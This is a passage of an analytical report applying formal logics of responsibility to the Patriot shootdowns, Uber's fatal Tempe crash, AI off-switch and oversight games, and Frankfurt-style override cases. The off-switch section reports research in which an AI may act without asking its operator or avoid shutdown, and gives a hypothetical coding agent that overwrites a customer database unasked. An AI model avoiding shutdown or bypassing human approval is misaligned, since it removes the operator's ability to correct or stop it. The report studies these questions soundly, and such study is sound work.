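No strategy avoids both harms in all three columns, so the crew did not know how to prevent them and, under Naumov and Tao's definition, is not to blame for two-sided harm. But waiting dominates launching at once, because it is better in the first column and equally good in the other two. Under De Giacomo and colleagues' definition, the crew has no excuse if the system would have reclassified the Tornado in time. If only the history is known, the crew has no excuse as long as the record is compatible with a timely reclassification.

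The result depends on whether the crew had a minute or less than ten seconds. If waiting would have left too little time to intercept a real missile, "no harm" in the middle of the last column becomes "battery hit". Waiting then no longer dominates launching at once, and the crew has an excuse again. An investigator using this definition therefore needs to establish how long the crew could have waited safely, which may be shorter than the time it had before the aircraft passed.

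Dominance seems the better standard for an operator in this position. Guaranteed success is too much to demand, and Naumov and Tao's definition excuses even a crew that ignores a chance to check with no downside. But waiting would not dominate launching at once if it let a missile through in even one very unlikely case, however many aircraft it might save.

### Trained trust in the machine

The Patriot crew had reasons not to wait. The Ministry of Defence found that the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training focused on recognising generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms. Hawley describes an organisational culture in which crews trusted the system "without question". Operational tests had already shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but operator training did not cover this.

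None of the three definitions represents this trust directly. In the models of Yazdanpanah and colleagues and of Naumov and Tao, the states that an agent considers possible always include the actual one, so what the agent knows is always true. These models can represent a crew that is unsure whether a friendly aircraft is a missile, but not one that is certain it is, as a crew trained to trust the symbol may have been.

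Replacing knowledge with belief in Naumov and Tao's definition would not solve the problem. A crew that trusts the symbol completely is certain that the target is a missile. Launching at a missile would avoid both harms, so the crew believes that it knows how to prevent them. When the aircraft is destroyed, the modified definition would blame the crew because it believed it could prevent the harm by launching, even though it did launch. A workable version would have to require that a different action would actually have prevented the harm, and explain why a crew with this belief should have taken that action.

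De Giacomo and colleagues leave trust out for another reason. They treat every behaviour of the environment that fits the model's assumptions as possible, without ranking any as more likely. A crew told that one alarm in five is false would get the same verdict as a crew told that false alarms almost never happen, even though the difference matters to whether trust is reasonable. Of the eleven targets that American units engaged, two (18%) were friendly aircraft.

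The Defense Science Board gives a more dramatic ratio of about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile engaged. This ratio shows why even a very low error rate could be expected to produce a few shootdowns, and why software designed for heavy missile attacks was a poor match for this war. It is not the probability that a given symbol stood for a friendly aircraft, because nearly all of those flights passed without a Patriot firing at them.

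Trust can enter the models indirectly, when the modeller decides which states an agent cannot tell apart. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after the launch, because it judged that he had enough evidence at the time to do so. In the model's terms, the board thought he could tell the two states apart by then, and so knew how to prevent the harm with his abort right. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and considers the reprimand unwarranted, since the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

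Central Command's summary was also less favourable than in the Tornado case. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command found that two batteries had misidentified the F/A-18 and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but it gave no more detail.

Hawley and the board may agree about what was on the screens but disagree about what the operators could distinguish. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to examine the shootdowns, was concerned about operators' apparent "lack of cognizance" of what their displays showed. An operator who has learned not to question the symbol may miss evidence on the screens that separates two states. The operator is to blame for missing it if the states count as distinguishable whenever the screens contain enough evidence, but has an excuse if distinguishability also requires the training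 to use that evidence. Requiring training fits what operators can actually do, but it also lets an army protect its crews from blame by training them badly.

The crew could physically stop the launch, although Hawley writes that an automated system in the hands of an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. A modeller could go further and take his remark literally, removing "stop" from the crew's available actions. The crew would then have no strategy for preventing even one-sided harm, and no responsibility. But this would treat every strong habit as an inability, and the model could not show what better training might have achieved.

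Hawley traces the operators' errors to decisions that designers, software engineers, trainers and commanders made years earlier. A model that includes those decisions must start its tree before the symbol appears. The effects of those decisions are also hard to express as guarantees. The British inquiry thought that a crew with a better picture of the surrounding airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Under a definition that requires a strategy guaranteed to succeed, a measure that only makes shootdowns less likely does not count as a way to prevent them.

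Dominance can cover such measures. The ground crew tested the Tornado's IFF equipment before take-off, but nobody was required to check in flight that it responded to a signal. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended such a check after every take-off. Procedures existed for failed IFF, but the aircrew could use them only if they knew it had failed, and the inquiry considered the instructions for flying without IFF misleading. A check therefore could not have guaranteed the Tornado's safety, and the Royal Air Force is not to blame under Naumov and Tao's definition. But if the check could have saved the aircraft and would never have made matters worse, omitting it was inexcusable in De Giacomo and colleagues' sense, even if the Patriot crew had an excuse for launching.

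## The Tempe test-car death: an abort right under delay

An abort right works only while enough time remains for the stop to take effect. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place without a crosswalk. An automated system was driving the car, a modified Volvo. The operator in the driver's seat could take over at any time by braking, steering, accelerating or pressing a knob.

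### The last six seconds

The times below come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The report draws on data from the car and video of the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| about 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
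| 5.6 | The system first detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The system reclassifies her several times and never predicts that she will enter the car's path |
| 1.5 | The system finds an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The system judges that a collision is imminent and begins a one-second pause before any emergency braking |
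| about 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The pause ends, and the car sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |
| 0.7 after impact | The operator brakes |

Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. No alert sounded for the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision, which was no longer possible when the pause ended.

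The Volvo had its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's setup switched off all of Volvo's driver assistance whenever the automated system was driving. The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's system would have warned the operator 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the operator had done nothing, the car would have missed Herzberg in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

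### The last preventable state

To turn this timeline into a game, divide it into tenths of a second. State 56 is the first detection and state 0 is the impact. In each state the operator can wait, which leads to the next lower number, or take over. The last preventable state is the lowest-numbered state in which this formula is true:

⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G¬struck

The operator needs time to react, and then the car needs distance to stop. A car that brakes from speed v at a constant deceleration a travels v²/2a before it stops. Without braking, it would cover that distance in v/2a seconds. With a reaction time r, the operator must therefore begin to respond at least this long before impact:

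```
r + v/2a  =  1.5 + 19/(2 × 9)  ≈  2.6 seconds
```

The car averaged about 19 metres a second over its last few seconds. Tempe police found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 metres a second squared. The 1.5-second reaction time is an assumption, since the NTSB gives no standard figure. It roughly fits the operator's behaviour, because she turned the wheel about 1 second after looking up and braked about 1.7 seconds after.

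The last preventable state is therefore state 26. With braking limited to 7 metres per second squared, it would be state 29, but that limit applied to the automated system, not to the operator. She looked down before state 56 and looked up at about state 10, so she was looking away from the road in every state in which she could have stopped the car.

Even an attentive operator might have missed Herzberg at first, because the car was still in a curve. It reached the straight part of the road 3.9 seconds before impact, which left about 1.3 seconds to begin responding. The NTSB subtracts the 2.1 seconds that a full stop takes and calculates that an attentive driver would have had 1.9 seconds from the end of the curve to apply the brakes. But a braking car covers only half the distance it would cover at its original speed, so the driver could have braked as late as about 1.1 seconds before the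 actual time of impact and still stopped in time. An attentive driver would therefore have had about 2.8 seconds to apply the brakes, which strengthens the NTSB's conclusion that there was probably enough time.

Herzberg's survival also did not require the car to stop short of her. In 17 of Volvo's simulations, slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and she might have survived a slower collision. State 26 is the last state from which the operator could guarantee that the car would not reach Herzberg, whatever Herzberg did. A modeller who counts a probable escape as prevention would choose a later state as the limit.

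### What the machine could still have done

The machine needed no reaction time, so its last preventable state came later than the operator's. With full braking, it could have stopped in time from state 11, a tenth of a second into the pause. When it detected the emergency in state 12, full braking would barely have been enough, if the brakes had reached full force at once. When the pause ended in state 2, full braking would still have left an impact speed of about 36 mph.

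Removing the pause alone would have achieved little, however. The system was designed to brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared and to increase its braking by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Under these limits, a car that began braking in state 12 would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph. After the crash Uber removed the pause, quadrupled the limit on how fast braking could increase, and let the system brake hard even when it could only make a collision less severe.

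These figures matter for the older achievement definition of seeing to it. If full braking counts as an action available to the machine, the machine removed the last chance of avoiding the harm, 1.5 seconds after the operator had lost hers. Even within its own braking limits, the machine could have begun braking as late as a little over two seconds before impact and still stopped the car in time. The operator had the last chance only if the modeller limits the machine's options to what its program would actually have done.

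### How ATL models represent delay

In an ordinary concurrent game structure, every joint choice takes one step, and the model does not record how long a step lasts. One way to represent a slow stop is to fix the length of a step and add a counter to the state. Here the first number gives the tenths of a second until impact, and the second gives the tenths until the brakes act:

```
(26, none) ── take over ─> (25, 14) ─> ... ─> (11, 0)  car stops short
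(25, none) ── take over ─> (24, 14) ─> ... ─> (10, 0)  car hits Herzberg
```

The same action succeeds in state 26 and fails in state 25. The longer the delay between the decision and the braking, the fewer states of ability remain:

| Delay before the brakes act | Last preventable state | States with ability, out of 57 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 11 | 46 |
| 0.5 seconds | 16 | 41 |
| 1.5 seconds | 26 | 31 |
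| 2.5 seconds | 36 | 21 |
| 4.6 seconds | none | 0 |

A delay of 2.5 seconds would arise if the system also applied its one-second pause to the operator's command. With a delay of 4.6 seconds, the operator would still have a stop button but could not use it in time after the first detection. A lower speed gives the operator more time. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited its cars to 25 mph. At that speed, with the same reaction time and braking, the last preventable state would be state 22.

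Counters are easy to understand but make models large. A delay of 15 steps can multiply the number of states by 16, and each further independent delay multiplies it again. *On-The-Fly Symbolic Algorithm for Timed ATL with Abstractions* (2025) calls this general problem state-space explosion, in which the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components acting at once.

Timed versions of ATL, which date back to at least 2006, build time into the logic itself. *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic* (Arias, Jamroga and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of model for them. In discrete-time models, each transition lasts a whole number of time units, so "take over" could be a single transition lasting 15 tenths of a second. But in a joint action, every agent's part must last equally long, so the machine could not change its plan while the operator was reacting. In Tempe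 the system changed its classification of Herzberg twice in the last 1.5 seconds, so a faithful model needs shorter transitions.

In continuous time, the model has clocks that all run at the same rate. A transition can require a clock to have a certain value and can reset clocks to zero. For the Tempe crash, one clock would start at the first detection and another when the operator takes over. The brakes act when the second clock reaches 1.5 seconds, and the car stops in time if the first clock then shows no more than 4.5 seconds.

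The formulas of timed ATL can also include deadlines. Counting in tenths of a second, this one means that the operator can make sure the car is standing still within 2.6 seconds:

⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F[0,26] stopped

A formula that requires the car to be stationary by the time of the original impact is false in state 26, although the operator can still save Herzberg there. Reacting and braking to a standstill take about 3.6 seconds, but the slowing car never reaches her. Using this formula would therefore set the last preventable state a full second too early. The formula should refer to the harm instead of setting a deadline for the stop. The NTSB's calculation contains the same mistake.

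Arias and colleagues prove that a computer can check formulas of their more expressive timed logic if agents base their choices only on their present situation. If agents have incomplete information and remember everything they have observed, no general procedure can check these formulas. This limit does not prevent an analysis of the Tempe crash, because the crash has a short, finite timeline.

### A right to take over or a duty to answer an alert

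The model can represent the operator's authority as a right to take over at any time. "Take over" is then available in every state, and ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G¬struck is true from state 56 to state 26. The operator could have prevented the death and did not, so she is counterfactually responsible.

The modeller can also treat her role as a duty to respond when the car sounds an alert, making "take over" available only from the alert onwards. The alert came in state 2, but stopping short takes at least 11 tenths of a second even with no reaction time. The formula is false in every state, so the operator could not have prevented the death. The car would have had to alert her 2.4 seconds earlier for her to be able to prevent it.

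If Volvo's warning had not been disabled, it would have come 2.5 seconds before impact. That would have been a tenth of a second too late for a full stop if the operator took 1.5 seconds to react, but in time if she took 1.4. Because the reaction time is an assumption, no verdict on a person should depend on such a small difference. An investigator should repeat the calculation with a range of reaction times and check whether the verdict changes.

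The alert version also combines the operator's ability to take over with her duty to do so. Even if she only had a duty to answer alerts, she could still physically brake before one. A more accurate model would keep "take over" available throughout and state separately when she has to use it. In that model, she could have prevented the death, but she would not have violated a duty that covered only alerts, because no response to this alert could have helped.

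Uber's operator had wider duties. The company's procedures required her to watch the road, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over to avoid a collision. This supports the version with a right to take over at any time. But according to the NTSB, Uber expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, not because the system had misclassified something. An operator who follows that instruction has to wait until she is sure, and every tenth of a second brings her closer to state 26. If she had waited until the machine recognised the danger, she would have acted in state 12. She had limited knowledge of what the machine had concluded, as the Patriot crews did, but she could check for danger by watching the road, whereas they had no such check.

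### The moral crumple zone

Only the operator was prosecuted. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The company had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. In 2020 the operator was indicted for negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with the Tempe crash. At the time of writing, the operator faced only the possibility of charges. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of an impact to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame when the system fails despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human.

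One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. The operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Early news coverage blamed human error, although the plant's design and its managers' neglect of maintenance had contributed to the accident.

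A formal model makes the same error if it starts too late. In the model of the last 5.6 seconds, the only agents are the operator and the machine. Uber has no choices to make, so the operator is the only human who can be responsible. The NTSB also gives the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it lists Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

Uber had made several choices before the crash that matter here. About five months earlier, it reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. It filmed its operators but seldom checked the recordings, even though checks had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. It also disabled Volvo's braking system. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's system and its own could run together, which suggests that a modeller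 may include this option before the crash too.

Once the tree includes these choices, the company can also be responsible. Under the guarantee reading, Uber could have prevented the death by not testing on public roads, but the same argument would make all car owners responsible for every crash involving their car. It is more useful to ask whether a narrower decision, such as leaving Volvo's system on, would have changed the outcome. This could not guarantee that the car would miss Herzberg, as the three remaining simulations show. Under the fixed-choice reading, which holds the operator's inattention constant, it would probably have saved her.

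An example by Baier and colleagues suggests how a model can also take account of Uber's influence on the operator. A prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires a gun that is already loaded. In the case they consider, guard 1 loads the gun, guard 2 does not fire, and guard 3 kills the prisoner. Under the strategic version of responsibility, guard 3 is fully responsible, because only he could still have saved the prisoner. Under the causal version, he is also fully responsible if he would have fired whatever guard 1 did. But if he fired only because guard 1 had loaded the gun, each of them bears half the responsibility.

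Uber's removal of the second person may have affected its operator in a similar way. The NTSB suggests that a colleague in the car would have reminded her of her duties and helped to spot danger. If she would have watched the road with someone beside her, then under the causal version she and Uber share responsibility for the death equally, provided theirs are the only two decisions in the model. If she would have used her phone anyway, and the colleague would not have stepped in either, she bears all of it. Under the strategic version she bears full responsibility in both cases, which is the pattern Elish criticises. To apply the causal version, an investigator therefore has to find out how operators behaved in two-person cars, which can't be learned from the log of a single crash.

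The model applies most clearly to Elish's argument when the operator's only task is to respond to alerts. In that case, there is no state in which she had the ability to prevent the death. An investigator can therefore check by calculation the claim that she had little real control.

The model is harder to defend when the operator may take over at any time. Under the formula, it is enough that she could act for three seconds, however long she had to stay alert to use them. The NTSB notes that people are very poor at monitoring automation and become less attentive as it becomes more reliable. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The formula leaves out the effort her strategy requires, as it does for the developer who has to stay at the desk all night.

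But the term "moral crumple zone" only partly fits the operator in Tempe. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she had accurate information available, since nothing blocked her view of Herzberg. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The model correctly implies that she could have prevented the death. Elish's objection applies to treating her as the only person who could have.

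## The off-switch and oversight games: a machine that chooses when to ask

If the Tempe operator could act only after an alert, she had no authority until the car sounded one. Some machines also decide whether to ask the operator at all, so the operator has a right of approval or veto only if the machine asks. Two games from AI safety research model this arrangement to study what incentives would lead a machine to defer to a person. They do not assign blame, so the verdicts on responsibility below are this report's own, reached by applying published definitions to the choices in each game.

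### Act, switch off or wait

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a robot moves first. The robot can do something for a person but is uncertain how much the action is worth to them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) points out that the game fits any situation in which an agent can defer a decision to a human.

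```
robot ── act at once ─────> Done (harm, if the action is harmful)
  ├───── switch itself off ─> Off
  └───── wait ──> operator ── switch off ─> Off
                     └─────── allow ──────> Done
```

Waiting gives the operator an approval right, because the robot does nothing until it has an answer. If the action is harmful, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G¬harm is false at the root because the robot may act at once. It becomes true only when the robot waits.

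The robot takes the option with the highest average value for the operator. Suppose it assigns a probability of 80% to the action being worth 10 and 20% to its being worth −20, and that the operator makes the better choice with probability p:

```
act at once:        0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20                =  4
switch itself off:                                        0
wait:               0.8 × 10 × p − 0.2 × 20 × (1 − p)  =  12p − 4
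```

If the operator always chooses well, waiting is worth 8, twice as much as acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is then never worse, however confident the robot is. But if p, the probability that the operator chooses well, is below two thirds here, acting at once is better. In their example of an unreliable operator, a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

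The tree is the same for every value of p, so the operator's strategic abilities are also the same. But p determines which operators receive a request. An operator who chooses well only 60% of the time never gets to decide in this example, and so is never counterfactually responsible. A reputation for careless approvals would protect an operator from responsibility by removing their authority to decide.

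If the robot acts at once and causes harm, it is responsible in both of Shi's forms, because it could have prevented the harm by switching itself off and it made the harm certain. If it waits and the operator allows the harm, both are counterfactually responsible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues include the robot's option to switch itself off only "for completeness", but the robot's counterfactual responsibility depends on it. Without that option, the robot could not guarantee safety, because the operator might approve its request.

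### Play or ask, trust or oversee

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend the off-switch game to a series of decisions. At each step a fixed program proposes an action. An AI player then chooses "play" or "ask", and the operator chooses "trust" or "oversee". By definition the two choose simultaneously, so the operator does not yet know whether the AI is asking. Their choices determine what happens to the proposal:

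| | Operator trusts | Operator oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | it goes ahead | it goes ahead |
| AI asks | it goes ahead | the operator's oversight process decides |

The operator cannot override an AI that plays, meaning one that acts without asking. Overman and Bayati exclude overrides to model settings in which forced intervention is too burdensome or infeasible. When the AI asks, the operator has something closer to a veto right than an approval right, because the proposal goes ahead unless the operator oversees. Overman and Bayati note that people cannot monitor every decision, so an operator who is not watching has implicitly made a choice.

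Suppose the proposal is harmful. The oversight process may replace it, shut the system down or leave it unchanged, so the analysis has to assume that oversight would block this proposal. The table then gives the verdicts for a single step:

| AI | Operator | Result | Could have prevented it, guarantee reading | Could have prevented it, fixed-choice reading | Saw to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays | trusts | harm | only both together | only both together | both |
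| plays | oversees | harm | only both together | AI | AI |
| asks | trusts | harm | only both together | operator | operator |
| asks | oversees | no harm | – | – | – |

In the third row, the AI asks and the operator trusts. The operator had no guaranteed way to prevent the harm, because overseeing would have achieved nothing if the AI had played. But given that the AI asked, the operator could have prevented the harm by overseeing. The operator is in Ben's position in the two-button example, and "I could not know that it would ask" is just as weak an excuse if only the harm counts.

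The AI cannot guarantee safety either, because it chooses only whether to ask and cannot withdraw the proposal. In the first row, where the AI plays and the operator trusts, neither could have prevented the harm alone on either reading. Under the 2018 definition by Naumov and Tao, only the pair is to blame. The seeing-to-it verdict on the operator in that row seems harsh. Trusting made the harm certain, but the AI gave the operator no opportunity to stop it.

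### When the operator sees the request first

The verdict on a trusting operator changes if the request arrives before the operator has to choose:

```
AI ── play ─> Harmed
 └─── ask ──> operator ── trust ───> Harmed
                 └─────── oversee ─> Blocked
```

This is the Montana clemency tree with the AI replacing the Board, the operator replacing the Governor, and harm replacing imprisonment, so the same verdicts apply. If the operator receives the request and trusts the AI, the operator saw to the harm and, on both readings, could have prevented it. If the AI plays, the AI saw to the harm, but nobody is counterfactually responsible for it.

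Under the guarantee reading, the simultaneous game leaves a counterfactual responsibility gap in all three harmful combinations. If the request is shown first, a gap remains only when the AI plays. In Jiang and Naumov's version of the clemency case, deciding in turn instead of at once also shrank the gap.

The sequential game fits an operator who is interrupted by a request and has time to read it. The simultaneous game is the better model when an operator must decide in the morning which of twenty agents to watch, before knowing which of them will ask, even if their requests later appear on a screen.

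The order of moves also affects what an investigator can learn when the AI plays. In the simultaneous game, the record includes the operator's choice, so the investigator can tell whether asking would have prevented the harm. The operator never chose in the sequential game, so applying the fixed-choice reading requires evidence of how they would have answered.

### Who answers when the machine did not ask

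When the AI plays in the sequential game, the only responsible agent is a machine. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) sets out an argument by the philosopher Robert Sparrow that such cases may leave nobody to hold responsible. Responsibility would have to fall on the developers, the user or the AI, but often neither the developers nor the user has enough control over an autonomous agent. The sequential game supports this argument about the user, since no choice by the operator could have helped. For the developers, the result depends on whether the model treats the machine as an agent separate from its designer.

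Suppose a designer writes a fixed rule under which a coding agent asks before deleting a file but not before overwriting one. The agent follows the rule and overwrites a customer database. The machine has no choice here, so it is the designer who chooses between playing and asking. The designer could not have guaranteed the database's safety, because the operator, if asked, might have allowed the overwrite. But the designer saw to the loss, just as the Board saw to Beach's imprisonment by denying his application.

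Now suppose the designer could have required the machine to ask, but left the choice to it:

```
designer ── leave free ──> AI ── play ─> Harmed
    │                       └─── ask ──> operator ── trust ───> Harmed
    │                                       └─────── oversee ─> Blocked
    │
    └────── require asking ────────────> operator ── trust ───> Harmed

└─────── oversee ─> Blocked
```

This is the Montana tree with the Legislature at the root. If the AI plays, nobody bears either form of responsibility for the harm, and the designer and the AI are responsible only for the gap.

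Calling the machine an agent therefore relieves its designer of responsibility for the harm itself. A modeller should give the machine its own fork only if the designer's choices left open whether it would ask. The case for giving one to the robot in the off-switch game is weak, because its beliefs about the action and the operator determine what it does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add a designer who programs the robot for an unknown customer. This designer can make the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, which strengthens its incentive to wait. But this also makes the robot less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from.

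Overman and Bayati trained two versions of a 30-billion-parameter language model on simulated office and household tasks, one to act as the AI and the other to stand in for the human. Across ten training runs, the AI version asked in risky states 99.4% of the time on average, ranging from 97.9% to 100%. Training therefore made asking very likely but did not guarantee it. Because no human took part, the result provides little evidence about real operators.

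### What the designer must be able to do

For the designer to count as able to prevent the harm by requiring the machine to ask, four assumptions have to hold:

1. The rule binds the machine, so that "play" is not available for the actions it covers.
2. The rule covers the harmful action.
3. Oversight blocks the action.
4. The operator oversees when the machine asks.

Training alone does not satisfy the first assumption, but a permission system outside the model can, by holding every covered action until the operator answers. Better communication between machine and operator cannot replace such a system. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that if the AI and the human have different information, an AI playing optimally may avoid shutdown even when it assists a perfectly rational human. It also shows that letting the two exchange limited messages can make the AI defer less.

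The designer can satisfy the second assumption without foreseeing the particular harm by making the machine ask about everything. If the other three assumptions hold and the designer knows they do, this rule also meets Naumov and Tao's knowledge requirement. But if delays also count as harm, the designer may not know any rule that avoids both harms, and would then have an excuse, like the Patriot crew with two-sided harm.

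Asking about everything also weakens the fourth assumption, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. If a rule sends every harmful action to the operator, the operator may pay little attention to each one.

The guarantee reading rules out the fourth assumption because the operator is free to trust. On that reading, the designer could have prevented the harm only with a further option, such as forbidding the action outright. The fixed-choice reading allows the assumption, but the result is awkward. A designer who left out the asking rule is responsible if the operator would have stopped the action, but not if the operator would have approved it without reading. A company could then defend itself by showing that its operators were careless. As in Uber's case, the model should therefore include the company's earlier decisions, such as how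 it trained those operators.

"The designer" may also be two parties. Baum and colleagues propose a scheme in which the deployer sets escalation triggers, such as high stakes or an unfamiliar situation, at which the agent must hand the decision back. The provider supplies the mechanism that makes the agent comply. If the triggers don't cover the harmful action, the deployer must answer for the omission. If they do but the agent acts anyway, the provider must answer. When the operator would have stopped the action, the fixed-choice reading assigns responsibility in the same way, because correcting the one failure would have prevented the harm.

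The two approaches differ if both parties fail. When the triggers are wrong and the mechanism is broken, fixing only one would not have prevented the harm, so under the fixed-choice reading, neither party is responsible. Baum and colleagues hold that the deployer and the provider can each be fully answerable for the same harm.

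## Frankfurt's intervener: a refusal that would have been overridden

An operator may approve a harmful action and later learn that refusing would have changed nothing, because someone was ready to override the refusal. Philosophers have argued about such cases since Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) introduced a story about two men, Jones and Black.

Black wants Jones to do something, such as commit a theft, but would rather not intervene unless he has to, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones will decide against the theft, he will make Jones decide for it, by a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with his brain. But Jones decides to steal for reasons of his own, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided the theft. Frankfurt argues that Jones is still as responsible as he would have been without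 Black, because Black's readiness to intervene played no part in what Jones did, and everything would have happened the same way without it.

Frankfurt meant this example to refute the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. He states the principle in his first paragraph and calls it false in his second. Several formal papers nevertheless treat him as its source. Naumov and Tao call it Frankfurt's principle and base their definition of counterfactual responsibility on it, and Shi cites the 1969 paper for the same idea. Frankfurt's paper doesn't support their definitions, though that doesn't make the definitions wrong.

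### An operator who approves gladly

Suppose a fixed program at a waterworks proposes closing the main valve, which would cut off a hospital. The operator knows this but approves anyway, to finish the shift early. Unknown to the operator, a supervisor has decided to override any refusal.

```
operator ── approve ─> Closed (harm)
   └─────── refuse ──> supervisor ── override ─> Overridden (harm)
                           └──────── accept ───> Open (no harm)
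```

Nobody is counterfactually responsible for the harm in Closed. The operator had no strategy that guaranteed the hospital's water, because the supervisor was free to override a refusal, and the supervisor never had a decision to make. The operator is also not responsible on the fixed-choice reading, since a refusal would have failed given what the supervisor planned. But the operator believed a refusal would work and approved anyway, so the operator is excused only because of a fact they did not know.

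Black would have controlled Jones's decision, whereas the supervisor controls only the valve. The operator could have clicked "no", and so could have done otherwise in the ordinary sense. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, still defends a version of the principle that requires only that the person was able to act otherwise on some occasion. The operator meets that condition, but counterfactual responsibility also requires a strategy that would have prevented the harm.

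This requirement resembles the principle that people are responsible for a consequence of their actions only if they could have prevented it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) traces this principle to van Inwagen and describes a counterexample by Rowe. You throw a switch that sends a train down a track where a dog is tied. Unknown to you, someone else would have thrown the switch if you had not. Like the glad operator, you could not have prevented the outcome, but Rowe holds that you are responsible for the dog's death.

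### Whether the override is a choice

Under Shi's definition of seeing to it, the operator is responsible because approving guaranteed the harm from the start and removed the last chance of avoiding it. The tree has the same shape as the one for clemency in Montana, with the operator in the place of a Board that denies the petition.

Now replace the supervisor with a script that closes the valve after any refusal:

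```
operator ── approve ─> Closed (harm)
   └─────── refuse ──> Overridden (harm)
```

Every outcome is now harmful, so the operator's approval did not remove a last chance of avoiding harm. Nobody is responsible in either of Shi's forms. The definitions thus treat the hospital's loss of water as unavoidable, like a truth of arithmetic. Higher-order responsibility doesn't help either, because nobody in this tree could have prevented the gap, or the lack of anyone responsible for the gap, and so on at every order.

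Frankfurt would reject this difference between the two trees. In a footnote, he allows readers to replace Black with a machine programmed to do the same, or with natural forces involving no will, and he thinks Jones's responsibility stays the same. Under Shi's definition, the same replacement means the operator is no longer responsible.

However, someone set up the automatic override. If the tree begins when an engineer decides whether to install the script, the engineer could guarantee the harm from the root, and installing the script removed the last chance of avoiding the harm. The engineer therefore saw to the harm, but the operator who gladly approved it still did not.

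A modeller has to decide which tree fits a supervisor who has overridden every refusal for five years. The record can't settle this, because a supervisor who considers each refusal and one who follows an order to ignore them all could both have produced it. The supervisor's instructions, and whether the supervisor has the authority to depart from them, are better evidence.

### Tests that need no guaranteed alternative

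Some accounts of causation concern what contributed to the harm rather than who could have prevented it. Under one test, a choice must be a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of conditions that together guarantee the harm but would not do so without that choice. Braham and Van Hees (2012) use this test in the theory they apply to Frankfurt's example in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*. When the supervisor has a real choice, the operator's approval passes the test because it was enough to close the valve, and if the operator had refused, the supervisor might have accepted the refusal.

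Braham and Van Hees add a condition they call "avoidance potential", which expresses the idea that one could reasonably demand that the agent act otherwise. If avoiding a contribution to the harm is enough to meet this condition, the operator has no excuse, because the operator could have refused and left the supervisor to close the valve.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) adapts the test to strategies. An agent is responsible if some (possibly empty) group of other agents has strategies that leave the harm avoidable but guarantee it when combined with the agent's own strategy. The operator meets this definition with the empty group, because approving guarantees the harm by itself.

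The supervisor also meets this condition, because the plan "override any refusal" guarantees the harm whether the operator approves or refuses, even though the supervisor never has to carry it out. Mu and Najib's numerical measure therefore gives the operator and the supervisor half the responsibility each. Shi's objection to blaming people for unexecuted plans also applies here. With the automatic script, nobody is responsible, because the harm is unavoidable whatever strategy anyone chooses.

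Halpern and Pearl's structural models reach a different result. Karimian (2025), in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution*, explains how they represent a situation by variables and by equations that fix the value of each variable from the others. For the waterworks, two equations are enough:

```
override = 1 if the operator refuses, otherwise 0
closed   = 1 if the operator approves or override = 1, otherwise 0
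```

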